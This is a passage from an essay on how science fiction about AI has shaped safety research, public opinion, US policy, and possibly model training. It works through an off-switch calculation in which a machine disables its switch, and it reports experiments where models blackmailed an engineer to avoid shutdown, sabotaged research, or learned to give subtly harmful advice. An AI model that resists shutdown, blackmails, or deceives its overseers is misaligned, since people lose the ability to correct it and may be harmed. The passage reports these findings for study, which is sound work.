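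value of leaving the switch alone = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

value of disabling it = 10 − 1 = 9

The machine disables the switch, though it has no fear of death and no ill will. Its designers could try to fix this by making it value being switched off too. If they set that value at 10, leaving the switch alone is worth 10 and disabling it is still worth 9, so the machine leaves it alone. But if they set it at 12, the machine would rather be switched off than do its job, and might behave badly so that somebody presses the switch. Any value between 5 and 10 would work, but only because the machine loses 1 by disabling the switch. If it lost only 0.1, the value would have to be between 9.5 and 10, and if it lost nothing, the value would have to be exactly 10. Even then, a machine that doesn't care whether people switch it off has no reason to keep the switch working, or to build one into its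 successors. Soares and his colleagues did not find a complete solution.

The famous film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) had already shown the problem. The spaceship's computer, HAL, reads the astronauts' lips, learns that they plan to disconnect it, and kills all but one of the crew. Researchers who thought about off switches had surely seen the film, so it may well have made the question familiar. Some of the influence also went from the research to the film, because I. J. Good advised its director, Stanley Kubrick, about computers only a few years after writing his own paper on ultraintelligent machines. The film offers no analysis of the problem. HAL seems frightened, and viewers can blame its actions on a fault or a breakdown. Researchers find the calculation above more worrying because nothing has gone wrong with the machine.

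*Go read some Vernor Vinge* claims that Vinge's essays of 1983 and 1993 contain basically all the concepts that people argue about in AI today. That is fair for the intelligence explosion, races between rivals and the difficulty of confinement. It is less fair for ideas about a machine's goals. In 1993 Vinge explained why a superhuman machine would be hard to control, but he said little about why one with a harmless goal would resist its owners, or how anyone could specify a goal in the first place. Those questions have occupied much of the field since. The claim covers only his essays, but his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* would not fill the gap either.

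Storytellers deserve credit for one central idea, though they weren't writing about machine civilisations. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned that learning machines would be as literal-minded as magic, which "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", in a passage that Musa Giuliano quotes at length. Wiener's example was W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. He also referred to the sorcerer's apprentice and the fisherman's genie. Wiener was describing what is now called the alignment problem, some fifty years before that term was common, and he explained it with tales his readers already knew.

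Besides the tales, he gave the example of a machine set to win a game, which will pursue victory under the rules its owners wrote down, whatever else they wanted. Yudkowsky returned to wishes in another essay of November 2007, "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", where he imagined a device that grants a wish to get your mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up. Researchers have since recorded many cases of AI systems that satisfied the letter of an objective but missed its point. Those cases are now the evidence for the problem, and the monkey's paw is still a useful illustration after sixty years.

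### Shared sources and shared tastes

Good is the main alternative to Vinge as the source of the idea of an intelligence explosion. His 1965 paper contains the whole argument, so a researcher could have learned it without reading fiction, and Muehlhauser's account of his own conversion shows that Good's words persuaded him. Vinge's fiction and the later research may therefore resemble each other because both drew on Good. Von Neumann is a less likely source because his remark about a singularity left out greater-than-human intelligence.

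Good is hard to treat as a separate source, because many people in the 1990s probably heard of him from Vinge. Good's paper had appeared in the technical volume *Advances in Computers*, and Vinge quoted it in a 1993 essay that circulated widely online. More's obituary also begins with Vinge's Singularity and then turns to Good, the mathematician Vinge credited. So although the idea can be traced to Good, many readers came across it through a novelist. Without Vinge, somebody else would presumably have revived Good's work eventually, since Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec were already writing about superhuman machines in the 1980s, in books that sold well.

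A more serious problem is that people who enjoy thinking about superintelligence may choose both the novels and the job. Harms concedes that his love of *Dune* and his transhumanism could both come from some inborn disposition. The effect on the statistics can be enormous. Imagine a million people, of whom 10,000 love questions of this kind. Half of those 10,000 read Vinge, and 2% of them go into AI safety whether they have read him or not, which makes 100 readers and 100 non-readers. Among the other 990,000 people, 1% read Vinge and nobody goes into the field. Then:

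share of readers who join = 100 / (5,000 + 9,900) ≈ 0.67%

share of non-readers who join = 100 / (5,000 + 980,100) ≈ 0.01%

In this example, readers of Vinge are about 66 times as likely to join, even though his books have no effect on anyone's career. So a survey finding that every AI safety researcher owned a lot of science fiction would be very weak evidence that the books influenced their careers. The useful comparison is among the 10,000, between people with the same tastes who happened to read the books and people who didn't.

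Astronomy has the same problem, and the link with science fiction is claimed even more often there. Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, noted a lack of strong statistical evidence for the link and surveyed astronomers in Britain twice to measure how common it is. Such surveys can show that many astronomers are enthusiasts and that many of those credit the stories with influencing their careers, but not how many would have become astronomers anyway. There doesn't seem to be a comparable survey of AI safety researchers.

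The selection argument accounts well for a general fondness for science fiction, but less well for Yudkowsky's page 47, where he could give the sentence, what he thought on reading it and what he did a few months later. It also can't explain away the reader of *Crystal Society* who took a particular distinction from the book and knew where it had led. A taste for big questions might have brought both of them to AI safety anyway, but by another route and perhaps years later. The field had only a few dozen people for most of its first decade, so when one of them arrived could matter a good deal.

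The way newcomers enter the field has changed since then. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies four ways the field's ideas have spread: online communities (including forums and career advice), forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. Fiction is not on the list, but it overlaps with at least two of the four. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story brought people to the forums, and *AI 2027* is a forecast that thousands of people read as a story. The information scientist Shazeda Ahmed has recently begun to look at this overlap in a talk, *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety*, which introduces her research into the utopias and dystopias that American AI engineers imagine.

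## What surveys and experiments show about the public and governments

AI safety researchers mostly name books as their influences, but most people know machines at war from films. In *The Terminator* and its sequels, an American defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware, starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off, and builds robots to hunt the survivors. People now use "Skynet" as a nickname for almost any computer system they distrust. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several films about AI, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

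Surveys have measured fairly well whether people recognise a story and whether they use it to explain AI, but have hardly measured whether it changes their opinions. Recognising a story doesn't mean using it to explain AI, and neither shows that the story changed someone's opinion.

### Knowing a story and reaching for it

In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and weighted the answers to match the population. They gave everyone who had heard of AI eight claims about what it might do, four hopeful and four fearful, based on common stories about intelligent machines in the English-speaking West. For each claim, they asked people whether they had come across it, how they felt about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely they thought it was to come true.

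| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited (8–10) | Concerned (1–3) | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
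| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Make us prefer AI's company to people's | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |

In the survey, the claim closest to *The Terminator* was that computers might become more powerful than people, with no mention of war, rebellion or robots. Nearly half the respondents knew this claim, and nearly half found it worrying. More knew the claim about replacing people, and slightly more found it worrying, but Cave and colleagues had meant that claim to be about jobs and added relationships by mistake.

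Before showing anyone the claims, the researchers asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 156 mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction and two named *The Terminator*. Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* got six mentions, probably because of its title. Far more people recognised the idea of machines overtaking people when they saw it in a list (44%) than mentioned fiction when describing AI in their own words (about 2%).

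In Budapest, by contrast, 50 of the 60 students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed brought up science fiction unprompted. The difference probably reflects the questions more than the countries. The Budapest students were asked to imagine a terrible future, which calls for a plot in a way that describing AI to a friend does not. Their interviews also lasted up to an hour, which gave them many more chances to mention a film.

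Most of the students thought science fiction contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Only six called it entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. One said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection didn't expect anything like them. The students typically put the worst futures 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that this distance makes the dangers seem less urgent. They also point out that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film, in which case *The Terminator* would make some people less worried about AI.

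Kelley and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. When asked where they had learned about AI, 40% named films or television shows, compared with 45% for social media and 42% for television reports. The survey also asked what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. Enough people answered with a film that the coders created a category called "Skynet or Terminator". This category was part of a larger group of futuristic answers, which 24% of respondents gave, but that group also included any mention of robots, automation or the future. One Australian was amazed by AI's potential but feared it might be "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)".

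Opinions differed greatly between countries. In the United States, 21% of those who had heard of AI thought it would be mostly good for society and 17% mostly bad, while in India 51% thought it would be mostly good and 8% mostly bad. Hollywood films reach audiences in both countries, so the films alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The sample may explain part of it, since the Indian respondents were all online and disproportionately urban, and people on Indian survey panels are known for giving the answers they think researchers want.

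### Whether films change opinions

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) at the University of Texas looked for a link between entertainment and beliefs about AI. They surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020. When asked what images AI brought to mind, 647 chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots. But only 228, or 19%, said AI could take over the world, while 624 said it could replace human jobs.

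About as many people got information on AI from entertainment (560) as from the news (572), and many used both. Those who named entertainment as a source were no more likely than the others to believe AI could take over the world. They were more likely to believe AI could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who followed the news.

Nader and colleagues did report a link between believing that AI could take over the world and finding AI in entertainment realistic. Of the 455 people who thought entertainment media showed AI realistically, 108 (24%) believed in a possible takeover, compared with 33 of the 175 (19%) who thought the portrayals unrealistic. They call this difference highly significant, but with these numbers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The discrepancy may arise because their test included people who gave a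 neutral answer on realism. The result is also weak evidence that films frighten people, because those who found the portrayals realistic were much more likely to be optimistic about AI's future.

In the survey, 35% thought the *Terminator* films' portrayal of AI was realistic and 49% thought it unrealistic. Even a firm link between finding the films realistic and expecting machines to take over would not show which came first, since people who already expect a takeover have a reason to call the films realistic. The team also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to small groups of students and staff. Only one participant thought a doomsday scenario was realistic, and that person expected a different one from the one in the films, in which an AI that is brilliant in one way and stupid in another destroys the world while trying to optimise some product. This is close to AI safety researchers' example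 of a paperclip-making machine.

A correlation between watching films and fearing AI can mislead in either direction. People who like both machines and science fiction may make the films look influential when they aren't, but a survey can also hide a real effect. Suppose that a film makes everyone who sees it slightly more worried, and that men are both more likely to see it and less worried to begin with. Take 100 men, 80 of whom have seen the film, and 100 women, 20 of whom have. Without the film, 30% of men and 50% of women would worry, and seeing it adds four percentage points in each case. Then:

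share of viewers who worry = (80 × 34% + 20 × 54%) / 100 = 38%

share of non-viewers who worry = (20 × 30% + 80 × 50%) / 100 = 46%

Viewers look less worried than non-viewers, even though the film made every group of viewers more worried. A researcher can correct for sex by comparing men with men and women with women, but can't correct for a difference the survey didn't record, such as a childhood love of robots.

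In an experiment for a 2018 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's decision. They later summarised the work for the political science website Good Authority. They also showed people a list of popular science fiction films and series, including several with killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so that they would have the films in mind when asked about the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether people objected more when the question called the weapons "killer robots".

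Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Only the most devoted science fiction fans were more opposed to the weapons, and more so if they had answered the film questions first. When people explained their views in their own words, they gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter therefore concluded that Americans' opposition comes mainly from fears about the weapons themselves.

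The link between seeing many films and opposing the weapons is only a correlation, because people chose what to watch. The researchers assigned the reminder at random, which makes its effect on the fans more convincing, but there can't have been many fans. If they were a tenth of the sample, the experiment compared about 50 who got the reminder with 50 who didn't. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, groups of 50 would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. For the whole sample, with 500 in each group, the figure is about six points. The experiment therefore makes a large effect on the general public unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

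The study also tested only the effect of a reminder. Americans who answered the weapons questions first had grown up with *The Terminator* too, and no experiment can remove the influence decades of films have already had on everyone. A film could have changed public opinion in the 1980s even if mentioning it to people today has no effect.

Other experimenters have changed what people read or watch. In a thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev presented AI either positively or as a Pandora's box, a source of troubles that nobody can put back. The two framings together made people feel more positive, but Obozintsev found no other clear effect on their emotions, perceptions or opinions. Participants still wrote about threatening computers and killer robots, which suggests that they used films to picture AI without taking their opinions from them.

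The psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues used a stronger design. They randomly assigned people to watch either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a different film, and took measurements at two points in time. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer understanding of humanoid robots, and people with a clearer understanding felt more closely connected to such robots. The random assignment supports the claim that the film improved understanding. The link between understanding and closeness is again a correlation, because people can't be randomly assigned a level of understanding. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that films about robots always make people more hostile to them.

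A similar experiment could test *The Terminator*. Suppose that 35% of each group worry about an AI takeover beforehand. Afterwards, 47% of those who saw *The Terminator* worry, compared with 37% of those who saw another film. A month later, the figures are 38% and 36%:

effect straight after the film = (47 − 35) − (37 − 35) = 10 points

effect a month later = (38 − 35) − (36 − 35) = 2 points

Subtracting the second group's change removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as those caused by alarming news that week or by answering the same question twice. The second group's film should be just as violent and exciting, because any frightening film might make people gloomier for an evening. A researcher who took only the first measurement after the film would report an effect five times as large as the one that lasted.

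None of these studies tested a story about machines fighting other machines. Cave and colleagues asked about computers becoming more powerful than people, Young and Carpenter asked about weapons that kill people, and the students in Budapest imagined humans fighting robots. The closest example is *Terminator 2*, in which a reprogrammed robot protects a boy from a newer model, but the Texas team used it to start a discussion of Skynet and the apocalypse. The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether a story like Lem's or Vinge's would affect its readers.

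### Killer robots in a campaign and in the newspapers

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched publicly in 2013, wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. Its name draws on the same imagery as *The Terminator*, and supporters of the weapons have accused it of using popular culture to frighten the public.

The evidence doesn't support this accusation. In an earlier survey, Carpenter had found that support for a ban was the same whether the question used the campaign's name or called it "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". She concluded that the campaigners were voicing a fear people already had. The political scientist Michael Horowitz replied in 2016 on Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics. He agreed that most people opposed the weapons in principle, but had found that more people supported them when the question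 presented them as necessary. An argument about military need therefore changes opinions more than a frightening name does.

The name has been more useful for getting attention. Carpenter found that it seemed to affect how the media covered the campaign, and journalists used pictures of robots from the Terminator films to illustrate articles about a possible treaty. A story can therefore help put a question on the political agenda without changing anyone's answer to it. For a separate study, *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events, because most writing about popular culture and world politics had relied on theory rather than observation.

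AI safety organisations have complained about the same pictures. Emilia Javorsky, for example, remarked that every early article on the Future of Life Institute's work had a Terminator in it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped to found the institute, complained at more length on its website that articles about AI risk typically show an evil-looking robot with a weapon and suggest that robots will rise up because they have become conscious or evil. He wrote that AI researchers worry instead about a very capable system whose goals differ from people's, which could do harm through an internet connection without having a body, consciousness or malice.

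Cave and colleagues worried instead that such images draw attention to robots with guns and away from present-day problems such as biased algorithms. They also note that British tabloids often put a picture of the Terminator robot beside harmless news about AI. People with lower incomes and less education are more likely to read tabloids, but only 39% of them had heard the idea that machines will overtake people, compared with 47% of the rest. This is weak evidence that the pictures don't spread the idea, because the survey didn't ask which newspapers people read.

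Tegmark fairly describes what the pictures get wrong, but that doesn't show whether they do any harm. They might frighten readers, make the subject seem silly, or just persuade more people to open the article. An editor could test this by showing different readers the same article with different pictures, then asking them what they thought it said and how worried they were.

### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

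People have become more worried about AI since most of these studies. In the Texas survey in 2020, 49% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future and only 20% were pessimistic. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In 2021, 37% said they were more concerned. By 2025, 50% were more concerned and only 10% were more excited.

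The Terminator films can hardly have caused this increase, since they were just as familiar in 2021 as in 2025. AI, however, had changed. As NatCen (2025) explains in the British Social Attitudes report, people began to deal with it directly after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Vicsek and Pinter conducted half their interviews before ChatGPT appeared and half in 2024 and 2025. The students interviewed later relied less on films and more on their own experience, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. Some thought using AI had shown them how exaggerated the films were, but others thought it made the films look more realistic.

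People in Britain now seem to worry more about losing jobs to AI than about machines rebelling. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a poll by King's College London in which two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. More than half wanted a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, and one in five thought AI would lead to civil unrest.

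People already feared extinction from AI before ChatGPT. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) describes a British Science Association survey in which 36% thought that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, and 60% expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years. Few people then had knowingly used an AI system more impressive than a phone assistant, so films could have had more influence than they do now. But Stephen Hawking and other prominent people had also been warning about AI in the news, and we can't tell from the survey how much films or these warnings influenced the answers.

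Changes in survey questions make it hard to track opinion more precisely. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a November 2024 survey of 3,513 people in the United Kingdom about eight specific uses of AI, most of which its researchers had also asked about in an earlier survey. Repeating the questions shows how opinion of each use has changed. Asking about specific uses also leaves less room for fictional images such as Skynet to influence the answers, since people have less need to imagine what AI in general might become.

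### WarGames and Reagan's computer security directive

Fiction might matter more in government, where a single viewer can have great power. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer nearly launches real missiles before it learns that nobody can win. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy in Washington.

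There is good evidence that President Ronald Reagan saw *WarGames* and asked about it. One of its writers, Lawrence Lasker, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties, and he arranged for them to see it. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity Policies*, the former White House press aide Mark Weinberg recalls watching it with them at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, Reagan described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether something like it could happen. According to the journalist Kaplan (2016), Vessey reported a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

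Fifteen months after that, on 17 September 1984, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on telecommunications and computer security. Kaplan says the president's question set off the memos and studies that led to it. He also reports that officials had worried about the danger for more than a decade.

Documents from the time show that much of the policy was older than *WarGames*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (2012), a presidential directive of 1976 extended communications security to defence contractors and ordered plans to protect other private institutions. President Carter issued a further directive, PD-24, in November 1977. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) contains an early draft of Reagan's directive and a covering note dated 7 September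 1983. According to the note, which doesn't mention *WarGames*, a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened a small group to rewrite PD-24, and the group first met on 29 August.

This omission proves little, since an official asking colleagues to check a draft had no reason to mention a film the president watched in June. The dates fit Kaplan's account, because the group first met less than three months after Reagan asked his question. According to the note, the draft also significantly changed the scope of the policy by including computers, which the 1977 directive had not covered and which are the subject of the film. But the dates fit another explanation equally well. Government offices were buying computers quickly, so anyone revising a telecommunications policy in 1983 might have added them. Real hackers were also in the news that summer, after a group of young people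 from Milwaukee broke into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory.

The directive is also about a different threat from the film's teenage hacker. A later draft, the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, calls for a coordinated defence against "the hostile intelligence threat", meaning foreign spies. Reagan's officials did not take up the film's other warning, about letting a computer launch missiles. The commander of the American air defence headquarters had told the film's writers that he liked that part best, because the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out of the process to save time.

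Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policies on nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union. He says Reagan watched them for entertainment and had formed his views on those subjects long before. This is compatible with Kaplan's account, though people sometimes contrast the two. A film can draw a president's attention to something he had never considered without changing his old convictions, and Weinberg agrees that *WarGames* stayed on Reagan's mind.

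The film most likely led Reagan to ask about a problem his own experts already knew about, and his question probably sped up a revision of the policy and may have widened it. A memo from June or July 1983 ordering the revision because of his question would make this conclusion much stronger. Evidence that the staff had already planned before June to add computers to the policy would weaken it.

One of those experts, Willis Ware, had helped to put the problem into the film. Ware was a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the American military, and had warned the Defense Department about break-ins for years. When Lasker and his co-writer asked him whether a teenager could get into a military computer, he told them that officers sometimes left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer who specialises in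 technology policy, concludes that Ware reached the government more effectively through a Hollywood film than by writing to it. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work as film advisers, calls this the "WarGames effect". The film mainly brought an expert's existing belief to somebody who could act on it.

The film's role in Congress is easier to document. Bankston says that committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking, and that legislators described it as a realistic picture of the threat. Those laws passed in 1984 and led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Legislators certainly used the film to explain the problem, but they might have passed the laws without it. The Milwaukee break-ins had given them a real case to discuss, and one of the young hackers testified before Congress in September 1983.

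### Mission: Impossible and Biden's order

The claim that a film changed President Joe Biden's mind about AI depends on one sentence from Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) with Biden at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden had not been worried about AI before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in it (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*).

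Reed assumes in this sentence that Biden was already concerned, and the rest of the article confirms that he was. Biden's cabinet and his council of science advisers had each discussed AI at two meetings. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how a program can imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording. In June 2023, the month before the film opened in American cinemas, he told a group of campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed to explain their concerns.

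Other outlets strengthened the claim as they repeated it. Boak and O'Brien published their article on 30 October, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" him to sign it. The A.V. Club went further in its headline, *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible—Dead Reckoning*, though the article quotes Reed's sentence in full. Neither outlet had new evidence. Reed had said only that the film added to Biden's existing worries about AI. He was an aide giving reporters his impression of Biden's thinking while the White House was promoting the order.

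The contents of the order show little sign of the film's influence. Boak and O'Brien trace one of its priorities, the labelling and watermarking of AI-generated content, to Biden's encounter with fake images and voices. The rule requiring leading developers to share their safety test results with the government is closer to what one might want against something like the Entity. But the order built on promises that the companies had already made to the White House, which they had announced in July, nine days after the film opened.

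## Whether AI models learn bad behaviour from stories about AI

Developers train language models on a large share of what people have written about AI, including novels, film reviews and research papers on how AI could go wrong. Some researchers worry that a model can learn from this text how people expect an AI to behave, and then behave that way. If they are right, stories about hostile machines could do harm without changing any reader's opinion.

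A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Descriptions of such AIs in training text may make the resulting model less aligned, a problem called self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described it in a March 2025 essay. He gave the example of a model trained to predict a blog post about powerful models having bad goals, and wanted AI companies to test whether this made the model more likely to adopt such goals. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as calling the problem "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

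### From a plot to a behaviour

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. To predict what follows "The ship's computer refused to open the door", it has to learn what computers in such passages usually do. At this stage it can continue the lines of many kinds of character, including saints, murderers and AIs.

Developers then train the model further, with examples, ratings and rewards, until it reliably answers as a helpful AI assistant. This makes one character the default but doesn't erase the others. The danger comes when the assistant meets a situation that this later training didn't cover and that resembles a story. For example, if it reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to switch it off and is having an affair, the most likely continuation of that text may be that the assistant blackmails the engineer.

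A small experiment shows that a description can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Researchers trained a model on statements including "Pangolin, a chatbot, answers in German" and "Latent, a company, makes Pangolin". When told it was Latent's AI, the model answered in German, according to Transformer. To do this, it had to combine the two statements and apply the result to itself.

### Training models on different text about AI

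Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by commercial standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Only the text about AI differed. One model got ordinary web text. Another got the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human beings such as HAL, about 9% of the data in total. Others got the ordinary text plus documents written by language models, in which an AI in a high-stakes situation chooses either the bad action or the good one and explains why. These documents made up about 1% of the total.

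The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. In a question based on *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' specification or the model's own values. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the team wrote no documents about them, to see whether any effect would spread to them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the rate on the 2,671 questions after the usual training as an assistant, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

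| Text about AI | Questions the documents covered | Other questions | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Aligned documents added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Random guessing would select the misaligned action half the time, so the model trained on ordinary text, at 45%, was close to chance. The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that bad examples do harm, especially because the team could afford to train only one model of each kind and found no rise on the other questions. The 74% result is much harder to dismiss. The good examples had a larger effect than the filter, and their effect persisted after the assistant training.

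After assistant training, the model that had received misaligned documents throughout behaved better than the one that had received only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. If they are right, removing hostile machines from the training text could sometimes make the finished model behave worse.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that these results partly failed to replicate on a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the aligned documents, another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

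On the original questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents did about equally well, and neither did worse than the third. When the copies worked as agents on longer tasks, their average scores did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results, mattered more than the documents. In a blackmail scenario, the copy trained on aligned documents behaved better than the one trained on misaligned documents, but this was one of seven conversational tests, and on another the order was reversed.

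The documents may therefore have worked mainly by making alignment familiar, however the AI in them behaved. But OpenAI tried only one collection and added it after ordinary pretraining, so its result doesn't show that the influence of text spread throughout pretraining would fade in the same way.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic has blamed science fiction more directly. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a test scenario to avoid being switched off. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Claude's training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged the blackmail or whether it came from another part of its training. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations,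 while the test had Claude acting as an agent with tools. They think Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as it expected an AI to behave, an expectation it had most likely learned from science fiction.

An experiment that changed the AI's name gives some support to the idea that models learn bad behaviour from stories about AI. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the same model misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt called it something other than Claude. This suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the name, and that without the name the model fell back on other patterns of behaviour. The result doesn't show that the model learned those patterns from fiction.

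The team also trained models on stories in which an AI follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. A language model wrote the stories, and none was about blackmail. Many showed an AI handling ordinary difficult conversations, and they described its reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. Training on a large collection of these stories and other documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

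This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that stories had made it worse, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause of a problem. Kutasov and colleagues did not train a version of Claude without science fiction, which would have been the direct test. They also reduced misbehaviour without using stories, by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%.

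### Novels or research papers

Neither experiment shows how much of the harm, if any, comes from fiction. The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* removed safety research as well as stories, and the synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film plots. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train one model without fiction about AI and another without safety research, then compare each with a model trained on both. Each of the original models took about 20,000 hours to train on an Nvidia H100 chip, which a large AI company could easily afford.

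Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, but only fiction about good AIs. They used more than 5,000 public-domain stories rewritten to include one, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a happy and steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than the synthetic documents. The documents resembled the test questions, while most of a long story is about scenery, plot and other characters. If the same is true of stories about hostile machines, *A Fire Upon the Deep* may teach a model less about misbehaving than a short paper on how an AI could deceive its developers.

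According to Transformer, Anthropic found that a Claude 4 model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own experiments, probably because its training data included published transcripts of them. This is one of the clearer cases of a real model picking up bad behaviour from particular texts, though the texts came from research, not fiction. A distinctive transcript is easier to recognise in a model's output than a plot shared by hundreds of novels, so cases like this may understate the influence of fiction.

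The best evidence that fiction alone can change a model comes from stories about people rather than machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 very short stories in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help insults the helper, who stays friendly but begins to give subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, up from 0.3% before training, and in none where the user stayed polite.

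The researchers then gave different kinds of character different quirks to see which the model would copy. When told not to do something, a story's helpful characters started talking about bees and its dismissive characters about crows. The trained assistant picked up the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. On this evidence, a berserker should have little influence on a chatbot, because the two have almost nothing in common. HAL is a more worrying example, because he is polite, capable and helpful before he starts killing the crew.

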